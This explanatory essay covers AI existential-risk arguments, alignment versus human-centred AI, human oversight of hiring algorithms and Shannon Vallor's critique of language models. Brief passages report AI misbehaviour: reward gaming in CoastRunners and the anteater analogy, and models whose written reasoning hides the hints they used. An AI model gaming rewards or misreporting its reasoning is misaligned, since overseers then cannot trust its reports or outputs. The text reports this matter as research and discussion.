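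The argument depends on counting lives that never begin as a loss. Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit saw it between the two wars, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. Some philosophers reply that extinction wrongs the people it kills but not people who are never born, since nobody exists to miss those lives. Defenders of Bostrom's view respond that we think it wrong to bury leaking nuclear waste that will poison people in 2300, though none of them exists yet. But those people will exist and be harmed, so the example gives us a reason to leave future people a decent world. That is a weaker claim than that we must make sure as many of them as possible exist.

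### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Many people distrust the argument because it can turn almost any probability, however small, into an overriding reason. Bostrom himself described the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous number of extra days of happy life. Pascal is nearly certain that the man is lying, but if he goes by expected value, he should hand over the wallet as long as the promised reward is large enough. By the same reasoning, a charity that claimed a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving the whole future could outrank every hospital.

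Hayden Wilkinson gave the best reply in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022). Suppose you can either save one person for certain or save a million people with a probability of 99.9 per cent. Most of us would choose the second. We would probably also accept a slightly lower probability of saving vastly more than a million. After enough of these trades, we end up with a tiny probability of saving an unimaginable number. Anyone who rejects that final gamble has to refuse one of the earlier trades, and so has to say that at some point no increase in the number of people saved can make up for a tiny drop in probability. That position is strange, but perhaps no stranger than accepting the final gamble, which would also mean giving the mugger your wallet.

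People worried about AI often give the simpler answer that 10 per cent isn't a tiny probability. That is true, but the argument depends on how much an action changes the risk. If one extra researcher lowers it by one part in a billion, her decision to join the field has odds similar to those of the mugger's offer, even when the danger is large. A treaty among the main AI powers might change the risk by whole percentage points, so the objection has much less force against treaties.

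### Thorstad's arithmetic

Thorstad accepts expected-value reasoning for the sake of argument but disputes the calculations. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that if humanity survives this century, it still has to survive the ones after it. If every century is dangerous, humanity probably doesn't have a billion years ahead of it, so there is much less future to save.

Suppose a programme cuts this century's risk of extinction from 20 to 18 per cent. The benefit depends on how dangerous later centuries are:

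| Risk in each later century | Centuries humanity can expect if it survives this one, counting this one | Expected gain from the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.1 centuries |
| 1% | 100 | 2 centuries |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 200 centuries |

In the first row, even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century, and the same is true for any other constant level of risk. So someone who thinks humanity will always face great danger has less reason to prioritise preventing extinction than someone who expects safety later.

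Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* applies a similar point to Bostrom's figures. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point sounds modest because it describes the total risk over a billion years. Humanity would need an average risk below about two in a million per century to have even that small a chance of lasting so long, and nobody has proposed a programme that could reduce risk that far. Thorstad also thinks that such calculations assume, without enough evidence, that future populations will be very large, when birth rates are falling in much of the world.

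His opponents can reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will fall sharply if we get through it. Philosophers call this the time-of-perils hypothesis. For AI, the argument might be that people have to align superintelligence only once, and it then protects them from pandemics, wars and badly built rivals. William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, and Fin Moorhouse call it a "tempting plan" to align such a system and then rely on it for other problems. The reply is coherent, but it requires the risk to fall very far and stay low for thousands of centuries. That is a second forecast, about the world after superintelligence, and there is even less evidence for it than for the first.

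The stakes are still large under Thorstad's result. If a century holds 10 billion lives, the 0.1 centuries in the first row amount to a billion lives. He weakens the claim that extinction outranks everything else by an astronomical margin, but anyone who thinks AI poses a serious risk this century doesn't need that claim.

### Counting only people now alive

One can argue for prioritising extinction risk without counting future generations. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a 1 per cent risk of killing them all means 82 million expected deaths, roughly the number of people who now die from all causes in sixteen months. The AI Impacts median of 10 per cent should not be used in this calculation, because the survey question also included futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

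The 82 million is the size of the problem. To set priorities, we need to know how much of the risk a given effort would remove. Suppose someone has a billion dollars to spend:

| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Expected deaths avoided | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8.2 million | about $120 |
| 0.001 percentage points | 82,000 | about $12,000 |
| 0.00001 percentage points | 820 | about $1.2 million |

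The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best global health programmes save a life for around $5,000. By that standard, the billion dollars should go to preventing extinction only if it lowers the risk by at least one part in 41,000. But American regulators are often willing to impose costs of more than $10 million for each death they prevent, so even the last row would meet their standard. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue similarly in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special concern for the far future, justifies spending much more than governments do.

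Harms that are certain need the same test. A regulator who knows that a hiring program rejects qualified women still has to find out what it would cost to stop this, and whether the employer would replace the program with something worse. Those answers are usually easier to get here, because an auditor can compare the program's decisions before and after a repair, whereas nobody can observe a fall in the probability of extinction. The table also covers only deaths, and most of the harm from systems in use takes other forms.

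Counting only living people doesn't always favour caution. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would one day prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 6 million more deaths, and the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least about 0.08 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent could easily believe that a year of extra safety work would achieve this, but someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent would have to believe that the year removed most of the risk.

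Extinction also loses its special status if future generations are not counted, because a disaster that killed half of humanity would then be half as bad as one that killed everyone. An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues on roughly these grounds that planners should concentrate on catastrophic risks instead of existential ones. It cites a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few usable warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or even billions. A plan that started from extinction would leave out such a war. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists on this wider class of disasters. For 18 of 24 AI risks, the group saw more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. The threshold for a catastrophe was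 much lower than extinction, for instance a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The five risks the specialists expected to do the most severe harm included false information and the centralisation of power, as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

All these calculations need a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that nobody has one reliable enough to guide policy. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, but no intelligent species we know of has built a superintelligence. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion, but there is no comparable theory of how AI would cause extinction. That leaves personal judgement. People can be good at judging the odds of elections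 because they make many predictions and learn from the results, which nobody can do for extinction. Even a long record on ordinary events wouldn't help much, since it takes a huge number of forecasts to tell whether someone who says 0.1 per cent should have said 1 per cent.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a related complaint in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch. They think that putting numbers on risks favours dangers with short and simple causes. In a longer chain, violations of rights could weaken a democracy, which could then fail to cooperate with others and leave humanity unable to deal with some later threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, yet longtermists give it far less attention. They admit that establishing how common the bias is would take empirical research.

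Governments can't avoid these judgements by refusing to write down a number. A minister who does nothing about extinction is acting as though the risk were small or beyond her control. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *AI as Normal Technology* that they haven't tried to quantify probabilities, but they mean to describe the median outcome, which is already a claim about what is likely. Unreliable estimates can be too low as easily as too high. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent implies 31 million expected deaths, so doubt about the figures is a poor reason to ignore the risk.

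Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is stronger when a policy has serious drawbacks and is justified only by estimates at one end of the range. A rule that makes companies secure their test environments is worth having whether the risk is 0.4 or 10 per cent, because it also prevents break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. A worldwide halt would restrict what billions of people may do and could delay useful medicines, so the difference between those figures matters a great deal. Citizens who disagree with the estimate can reasonably ask for more than another person's intuition before they accept such a restriction. AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute have mainly measured how large people think the risk is. The expected-value argument also requires an estimate of how much a particular law or research programme would reduce it. There are only guesses about that, and better surveys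 of the kind described above wouldn't supply the answer.

### Who bears the harm

Some critics would reject the calculation even if its figures were perfect, because adding up expected deaths across humanity hides who suffers now, who profits and who had a say. Suppose police software causes 100 wrongful arrests, most of them in one poor district, and each arrest is a hundredth as bad as a death. The calculation would give all 100 arrests together the same weight as a one-in-8.2-billion change in the risk of extinction. A company could claim a benefit of that size for almost any safety project, and nobody could check it.

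Loi and colleagues argue that the method looks neutral because everyone agrees extinction is bad, but it favours a utilitarian view of ethics. On a rights-based view, a benefit elsewhere can't simply cancel the wrong done to the people arrested. They accept that future people matter and reject only the claim that such calculations should decide what we do.

The objection is more precise if we compare people's claims one at a time instead of adding them up. A programme that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points improves each person's chance of survival by one in 100,000. Someone about to lose her home because a program wrongly flagged her for benefit fraud has a much stronger claim to help than any one of those people. On this view, 8.2 billion weak claims don't combine into a strong one. Emma Curran argues similarly in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022)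 that most efforts against catastrophe give each future person only a very weak claim to our help.

The best reply is that extinction is also unjust. It would kill the data worker, the wrongly arrested man and everyone else, so giving extra weight to the worst-off doesn't remove the reason to prevent it. Most of the people at risk have no shares in an AI company and no vote where it operates. If Hubinger's estimate is right, each of them has a more than one-in-ten chance of being killed within a decade by a technology they never agreed to. Axios compares his warning to a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Each passenger could object to that risk without adding up anyone else's losses, and so could anyone exposed to the risk from AI.

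This reply works best against companies that create the risk. It is less useful to a funder choosing between alignment research and legal aid for people whom software has wronged, because the funder isn't endangering anybody. The funder must still consider how large each claim is and whether claims should be added together at all, and philosophers disagree about both. But many present harms don't involve such a choice. An employer can fix a biased hiring program without taking resources from alignment research, and it owes the rejected applicants that fix however likely extinction is.

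## How does human-centred AI differ from aligning AI with human values?

Alignment is about what a system's goals should be, while human-centred AI is about what people should still do, decide and control when they use the system. An employer that wants to fix a biased hiring program has to decide both what the program should look for and which decisions its recruiters should keep, and it can get one right and the other badly wrong.

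### What "aligned with human values" can mean

People who say that AI should be aligned with human values often mean quite different things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguished six goals that an aligned system might have. He mostly considered one system working for one person. The table applies his distinctions to a program that ranks job applicants for an employer.

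| The system follows | What the program would do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Rank applicants by how closely they resemble the firm's best staff, because the employer said so | The best staff happen to be keen rowers, so rowers come top |
| Expressed intentions | Look for people who would do the job well, which is what the employer meant | The employer may intend something wrong, such as keeping out older people |
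| Revealed preferences | Learn from the employer's past hiring choices | Those choices may reflect prejudice or haste |
| Informed preferences | Choose as the employer would if she were rational and knew all the facts | A rational, well-informed employer can still be prejudiced |
| Interests | Do what is objectively best for the employer | Her interests may conflict with the applicants' |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, by the standards of a person or a society | People disagree about what is fair |

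Gabriel uses the boat-racing game CoastRunners to illustrate the trouble with instructions. Researchers trained a program to get a high score, and it went round in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

Learning from people's behaviour avoids this kind of literalness but has problems of its own. People sometimes choose things that harm them, and some want to harm others. People also get used to bad treatment. A woman who has faced discrimination all her life may apply only for junior jobs, and a program that learned from her applications would keep suggesting them. The machines Russell proposes would learn what people want from their behaviour, so they would have to deal with this.

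Gabriel prefers the last goal, values, because moral principles can combine a user's wishes with limits on them. An employer could then set the requirements for a job but could not tell the program to reject pregnant women. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes treating values as the criteria people use to make choices, except those that are only a means to something else. Researchers could then ask people about real choices they had made.

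Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and choose the values later, as some hope to do. Developers often train an agent to maximise a reward, which suits moral theories that add up benefits better than theories based on rights. Suppose a hiring program earns 1 point for each good hire and loses 5 for each person it rejects because of her religion. It will reject someone for her religion whenever doing so brings at least six more good hires. A right against discrimination is meant to rule this out whatever the gain.

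### Whose values?

A hiring program affects many people besides the employer who pays for it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), which Gabriel co-wrote, notes that alignment research has tended to assume a single human operator. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the same problem for AI assistants, whose developers must decide how much weight to give people other than the user.

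Gabriel looks for fair ways to choose principles for AI, and discusses three. He doesn't think the answer is to find the true morality and program it in, because even someone who had found it couldn't persuade everyone else, and would end up imposing it on them.

Developers could start from what most people already accept, such as human rights. That would forbid racial discrimination in hiring, but wouldn't settle how to weigh experience against potential. They could also ask what principles people would choose without knowing their own beliefs or place in society, an idea Gabriel takes from the philosopher John Rawls. Someone who might turn out to be either the recruiter or the rejected applicant would presumably want a system that was fair to both. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people in this position would also want opportunities for human control, because they value their own freedom.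 Finally, people could vote, or developers could combine their preferences by a formula. But Kenneth Arrow and later economists proved that no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy a few mild conditions at once.

Preventing extinction requires much less agreement than choosing values for a whole society. Gabriel distinguishes a *minimalist* aim of avoiding unsafe outcomes from a *maximalist* aim of following the best values for a whole society. People who disagree completely about fair hiring can still agree that AI shouldn't kill them. The arguments of Carlsmith and of Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't depend on settling whose values count. That question becomes pressing once a system that is safe in this minimal sense starts making decisions about people's lives.

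Developers also have to check which values a model expresses in practice. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis, compared the answers of PaLM, a 2022 Google model, with those that people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey. PaLM's answers about whether respondents would object to homosexual neighbours were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. Small changes in a question's wording could also change PaLM's answer. PaLM is long out of date, but newer models need the same check, and asking a chatbot a single question would be a poor way to do it.

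### From computer interfaces to European law

Human-centred AI grew out of research on how people use computers. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) places it in the tradition of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who wanted machines to extend human abilities. According to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023), human-centred technology emerged in the 1980s, when technology-first approaches were having problems.

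Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wrote the best-known version of human-centred AI. In 1978 two engineers, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, published a scale of ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Each step up takes some control away from people. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this trade-off is often unnecessary, because automation and human control are separate dimensions and a good design can have plenty of both. A modern camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still decides what to photograph and when.

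Shneiderman doesn't want a person involved in everything. An airbag has to open before anyone could approve it, so it needs careful design and testing instead. Other activities are ones people want to do themselves, as people learning the piano mostly do. He also sees danger in both excessive automation and excessive human control. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system that relied on a single sensor. The manual didn't mention the system and Boeing hadn't trained pilots to override it, with deadly results. A drunk driver who starts a car can also kill, and a lock that tests the driver's breath prevents this by taking away some of his control.

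Much of Shneiderman's proposal concerns organisations more than user interfaces. He wants systems to keep records as an aircraft's flight recorder does, companies to review failures and near misses, and outsiders such as regulators, auditors and insurers to check the companies' work.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li gave the phrase a broader meaning in 2018, when she argued that AI should enhance people's abilities instead of replacing them, draw on a deeper understanding of human intelligence, and be developed with attention to its effects on society. The following year she helped found Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which brings computer scientists together with lawyers, doctors and social scientists. Shannon Vallor's version focuses more on human character and judgement.

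The European Union wrote the idea into policy. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI that list "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the stated purpose of promoting "human-centric" AI. Its Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, although the rules for these systems don't apply yet. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. *Better together* explains that this oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone.

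### What each approach finds in a hiring tool

Suppose an employer uses a language model to score applications, and a recruiter interviews people from the top of the list. Someone working on alignment would compare how the model scores applicants with how it should score them. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which language models that screened résumés favoured names associated with White people in 85 per cent of cases. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models also preferred résumés they had written to equally good ones by humans or other models, with a measured bias of 67 to 82 per cent in the leading models. An applicant who used the same model as the employer would have an unintended advantage. A researcher can detect both biases by changing only the name on a résumé, or only its author, and scoring it again.

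A recruiter who sees only the model's shortlist would probably not notice a bias against women. If 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply, and the model shortlists 300 men and 240 women, she sees 540 good candidates but not the women who should have been on the list. An auditor with the complete records would notice the gap, and New York City already forbids employers to use such tools without an independent bias audit. Human-centred design can therefore catch this fault if it includes records and audits of the kind Shneiderman recommends, but not if it only gives a recruiter the power to override the model.

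Now suppose engineers repair the model so that it ranks applicants exactly as a fair and well-informed employer would. The recruiter may still approve every list without reading it, and gradually lose the ability to judge applicants herself. A rejected applicant may have no way to correct a wrong date in his file or find out who decided against him. Tests of the model's goals would not reveal these problems, because the goals are fine.

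Job applicants seem to value procedural protections for their own sake. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between descriptions of hiring processes. They were about 29 percentage points more likely to choose a process if a human decided after the AI made suggestions than if the AI decided alone. A right to appeal raised the probability by 16 points and a bias audit by 7. If people wanted these protections only to correct errors, they should have valued them more when the AI made more errors. They valued appeals and audits about equally regardless of the AI's error rate, though the result for human involvement was less clear. The choices were hypothetical, and someone who needs a job may accept whatever process the employer uses.

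Both approaches can also overlook harm to people other than the user. An employer may want staff who are desperate enough to accept illegal working hours. A hiring program could serve that intention perfectly while an attentive recruiter controls every decision. Objecting to the program requires counting the applicants' interests as well as the employer's, so human-centred designers also have to decide whose values matter.

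### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Human-centred AI offers little protection if the people in charge can't tell when the machine is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan compared 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people behave. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them.

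One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine and check less carefully. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. People who overrule a machine often make things worse. American judges frequently rejected a program's advice to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on White ones with the same risk score. Showing people an explanation of the machine's output doesn't reliably help either, and can lead them to trust bad advice more.

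Green found some contrary evidence in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening program's errors. But he thinks the usual policies do harm by making a faulty program look safe and letting the officials who bought it blame a junior employee when it goes wrong.

Two later experiments tested oversight in hiring. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. The professionals chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done a task, such as adding up numbers, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Some professionals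 got no advice, some got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some got advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Those who received no advice somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. But even when either AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. Rejecting so much of the advice did not remove the bias from the advice they accepted.

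Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much heavier reliance. They asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview, based on résumés that signalled race through names and club memberships. Without AI, or with neutral AI advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often. With biased advice, they chose the favoured group up to 90 per cent of the time. HR Dive reported that when the advice was severely biased, participants' choices were only slightly less biased.

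The candidates in this experiment were equally qualified, which may explain much of the difference. Nothing in an individual résumé showed that the advice was wrong, so participants lost nothing by following it. To resist it, they had to notice a pattern across several choices. The professionals in the European study had already stated their own preferences and saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview scores, so they had more reason to reject the machine's advice. In both experiments, though, biased advice led the humans in charge to make biased decisions.

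Defenders of oversight can point out that many experiments use people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, and the evidence for the bias was much weaker where experts did a task from their own work. That is a reason not to apply results from paid online volunteers directly to hospitals or courts. But good tools can make experts careless too. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes earlier research in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI than with a better one, apparently because they stopped making an effort with the better one.

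Another answer is to improve the overseer's job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that researchers have neglected how employers organise this work. A recruiter who must approve 300 rankings a day will probably do it badly, however clear the screen is. Preparation may also help a little. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. Taking the test could raise their selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by 13 per cent.

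EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the European study, recommends combining individual oversight with better software, training, clear rules on when to override, and regular checks on results. These ideas came largely from interviews and workshops, and the experiment didn't test them. Green would go further, requiring public agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

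Green's evidence is a serious objection to any law that treats one person's power to overrule a machine as enough protection. It is a weaker objection to Shneiderman's proposal, which relies on records, reviews and outside inspectors as well as on the user. Green's remedy also keeps people in control, but they exercise it before anyone uses the system.

### Can any company call its products human-centred?

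The label "human-centred AI" is easy to adopt because no company would advertise AI that ignored people. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* calls it an umbrella term and collects several definitions. One requires only that designers remember their algorithm is part of a larger system that includes humans, while another requires attention to users, communities and society as a whole. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) lists attributes that include empathy, trust, human values and "human-centric design", the last of which is nearly circular. *An overview of research on human-centered design* (2023) criticises the approach for not specifying how to achieve its aims.

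Even Shneiderman's two dimensions are hard to measure. He describes spell checking as automation that designers have built carefully to preserve the user's control, but *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, explaining the same framework, gives a word processor with a spell-checker as an example of low control. If experts can't agree on how much control a spell-checker gives its users, a company could probably describe almost any product as giving them a lot.

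Some researchers have tried to make the idea more precise. *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) defines such tools as interactive software that strengthens human abilities while addressing concerns such as fairness, accountability and privacy. Experts consulted for the paper found this definition useful, but one objected that it covers only the tool and not the reason for building it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) asks designers to write down a system's task, risks and intended outcomes. For software that scores video interviews, these include unfair discrimination, time taken to hire, and how well new hires perform. An outsider could check a company's claims against such a list.

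*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two conditions that are easier to fail than alignment with human values. The system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A hiring tool fails the first condition if it keeps penalising career breaks after the recruiter has explained that they don't matter. It fails the second if the recruiter can't explain the ranking and the supplier says the decision was hers.

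Alignment faces much the same complaint, since a company can just as easily announce that its model shares human values. Gabriel notes that published codes of AI ethics use the same words, such as "fairness", while their authors disagree about what those words require. Either claim means little until the company says what result would prove it wrong.

### Could people supervise a system more capable than themselves?

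Human oversight gets harder to justify as machines improve. Suppose an overseer corrects half of a tool's mistakes but overrules 5 per cent of its correct decisions. The table shows the results for 1,000 yes-or-no decisions.

| Tool's mistakes without her | Mistakes she corrects | Correct decisions she spoils | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 35 | 185 |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 |

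She greatly improves the worst tool and nearly triples the mistakes of the best one, though her own skill hasn't changed. An employer who looked only at average accuracy would remove her, but she could still be worth having if the ten mistakes she corrects are the most dangerous ones, or if she overrules the tool only when she is sure.

In AI safety, *scalable oversight* is the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people can't fully check. One approach is to give the human judge help from another AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of how to help people judge the output of an AI they know is usually right. The studies found that it is difficult to give people useful help even now, long before anyone has to supervise a superintelligence.

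Shneiderman didn't design his framework for a superintelligence, and its recommendations conflict when applied to one. He recommends strong human control for complex tasks that people understand poorly, and full automation for tasks that are too fast for people. A superintelligence defending a country's power grid against hackers would be doing both kinds of task at once.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines ants trying to control humans who want to serve them. A fungus is killing the ants, who can't understand infection. If the humans are only allowed to give information, the ants can't use it. If the humans are only allowed to take actions that ants recognise, they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug. If the ants reward humans for killing anteaters, the humans may breed anteaters to kill them. The humans could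 instead do whatever the ants would want if they understood everything, but then the humans are the ones working out what that is.

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote this story about alignment, and he assumes that the humans obey. It raises an equal difficulty for human-centred AI, because people who insist on understanding each decision may keep control only by giving up most of what a superintelligence could do for them. The comparison has limits, since people can reason about things they have never seen and can ask for explanations. Conitzer suggests that many alignment researchers may actually be thinking of systems much closer to human ability.

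Defenders of human-centred AI can answer that people shouldn't build systems they can't supervise. Shneiderman wants computers to remain tools and objects to calling them teammates. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect people to stay in control by limiting what AI may do. This is sensible advice for a hospital or a bank, and a regulator can enforce it. It is harder to follow when a rival company or country gains an advantage by letting its systems act without human approval. Human-centred design can't remove that pressure by itself, so its defenders would also need rules that bind competitors.

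## What does Shannon Vallor argue?

Competition isn't the only reason people might give up control over AI. Shannon Vallor thinks many will hand over their decisions willingly, because they have come to believe that machines think better than they do. Vallor is a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, and worked as a visiting AI ethicist at Google from 2018 to 2020. Her best-known book is *The AI Mirror* (2024). She makes four main arguments:

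- AI systems such as ChatGPT are mirrors of recorded human thought, not minds.
- The word "superhuman" reduces people to performers of tasks.
- The real existential danger is that people will surrender to machines their judgement and the work of shaping their own lives.
- Moral skill needs practice, so people can lose it when machines take over the occasions for practising it.

Any of these claims could be true even if the others were false. For example, a chatbot that had a mind could still weaken its users' judgement.

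### Are language models only mirrors?

In her inaugural lecture of October 2024, *In a Mirror, Dimly*, Vallor compares a language model with a bathroom mirror. The training data are the light, the learning algorithm is the polished glass, and the answer on the screen is the reflection. She says a reflected mind does not think, just as a reflected face has no warmth or depth. In an interview for Nonprofit Quarterly (Gordon, 2024), she said the light comes from only part of humanity, because the data contain far more from men, English speakers and rich countries than from everyone else. She limits the metaphor to systems that learn from what people say and do, so it doesn't cover AlphaFold, whose data describe proteins.

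The metaphor combines the claims that language models have no experience, don't reason, and can only repeat the patterns of the past.

Vallor treats experience as part of what thinking is. In Nautilus' *AI Is the Black Mirror* (2024), she compares thinking without experience to water without the hydrogen. In her sense of the word, no system without experience can think, however good its answers are. But this implies very little about what a system can do, since a program that doesn't think in this sense might still prove a theorem or empty a bank account.

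Vallor's position does not depend on a belief in souls, although Mark Bernstein (2025) wrote, in a blog post named after her book, that nobody could now defend it without something like that belief. He said he had held much the same view himself in 2024. Vallor told Nautilus that she has no objection in principle to machine minds, and she finds it conceivable that the brain does some kind of biological computation. She denies only that anyone has built a machine mind yet. It is hard to say how we would recognise one, since there is no agreed test for experience in a machine.

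Vallor's evidence that models don't reason comes mostly from their mistakes. In an old puzzle, a traveller has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. Vallor told New Humanist in 2024 that when researchers asked models how to take just a goat across, even the latest ones proposed several pointless trips back and forth. They had matched the wording of the famous puzzle and given the kind of answer that usually follows it. She concluded that models only mirror common patterns, even when they get the answer right.

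The goat example is good evidence about how those models reached that answer, but weak evidence about any other. Later models have overcome many failures of this sort.

Vallor made a better argument when her interviewer at Nautilus brought up o1, an OpenAI model that works through problems in steps. She said that if you ask a model how it reached a conclusion, it invents a plausible account afterwards. Researchers at Anthropic later found some support for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time. For DeepSeek's R1, the figure was 39 per cent.

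But people do this too. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. We don't conclude from this that shoppers never reason.

Vallor says that AI can't enter the "space of reasons", the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's phrase for the activity of giving and challenging justifications. Hudson (2025), in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, replies that Sellars asked only that a speaker be able to justify what she says, and that this sounds like something language models can do. He also cites ELIZA, a 1966 program that made its users feel understood, but this example is less helpful because ELIZA mostly turned their sentences back into questions and couldn't justify anything.

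#### The mathematics of 2026

Vallor's third claim, that models can only repeat the past, is the easiest to test. In her lecture she describes asking a GPT model what kinds of stories nobody has written yet, and getting a list of familiar themes. She accepts that the randomness developers build into the output can produce surprises, but she calls these just wilder guesses from the same data.

Schneier's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) recounts that in May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place a large number of points anywhere on a flat surface. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only very slightly faster than the number of points. To disprove this, someone had to show that arrangements with more such pairs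 exist, and in 80 years no mathematician had done so. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a general-purpose model solved the problem in one attempt.

The model can't have copied this result from its training data. Vallor doesn't appear to have responded to it publicly. She could say that the model recombined published techniques, which is probably true. But most human proofs do the same, so by that reasoning most mathematicians would be mirrors too.

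Vallor's mirror metaphor also leaves out part of how developers now train these models. After a model has learned from human writing, developers give it problems with checkable answers and reward it for getting them right. The model can then learn from successful attempts that no person wrote down, so some of what it learns no longer comes from human writing.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that models can only reproduce old patterns, at least where someone can check the answer. They don't show that the models have experiences. The science of whether they really reason is "far from settled", according to Quanta Magazine's essay. Schneier still thinks AI models are nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians.

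Vallor's claim holds up better in ethics and politics, where there is no answer to check. Suppose someone had trained a model on everything people had written by 1700. Most of that writing took slavery for granted, and rewarding the model for correct answers would not have taught it that slavery was wrong. A user who already had doubts could have asked it for arguments against slavery and got those made by a few dissenters. But a user who asked how to run a plantation would have got an answer that took slavery for granted.

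### What does "superhuman" leave out?

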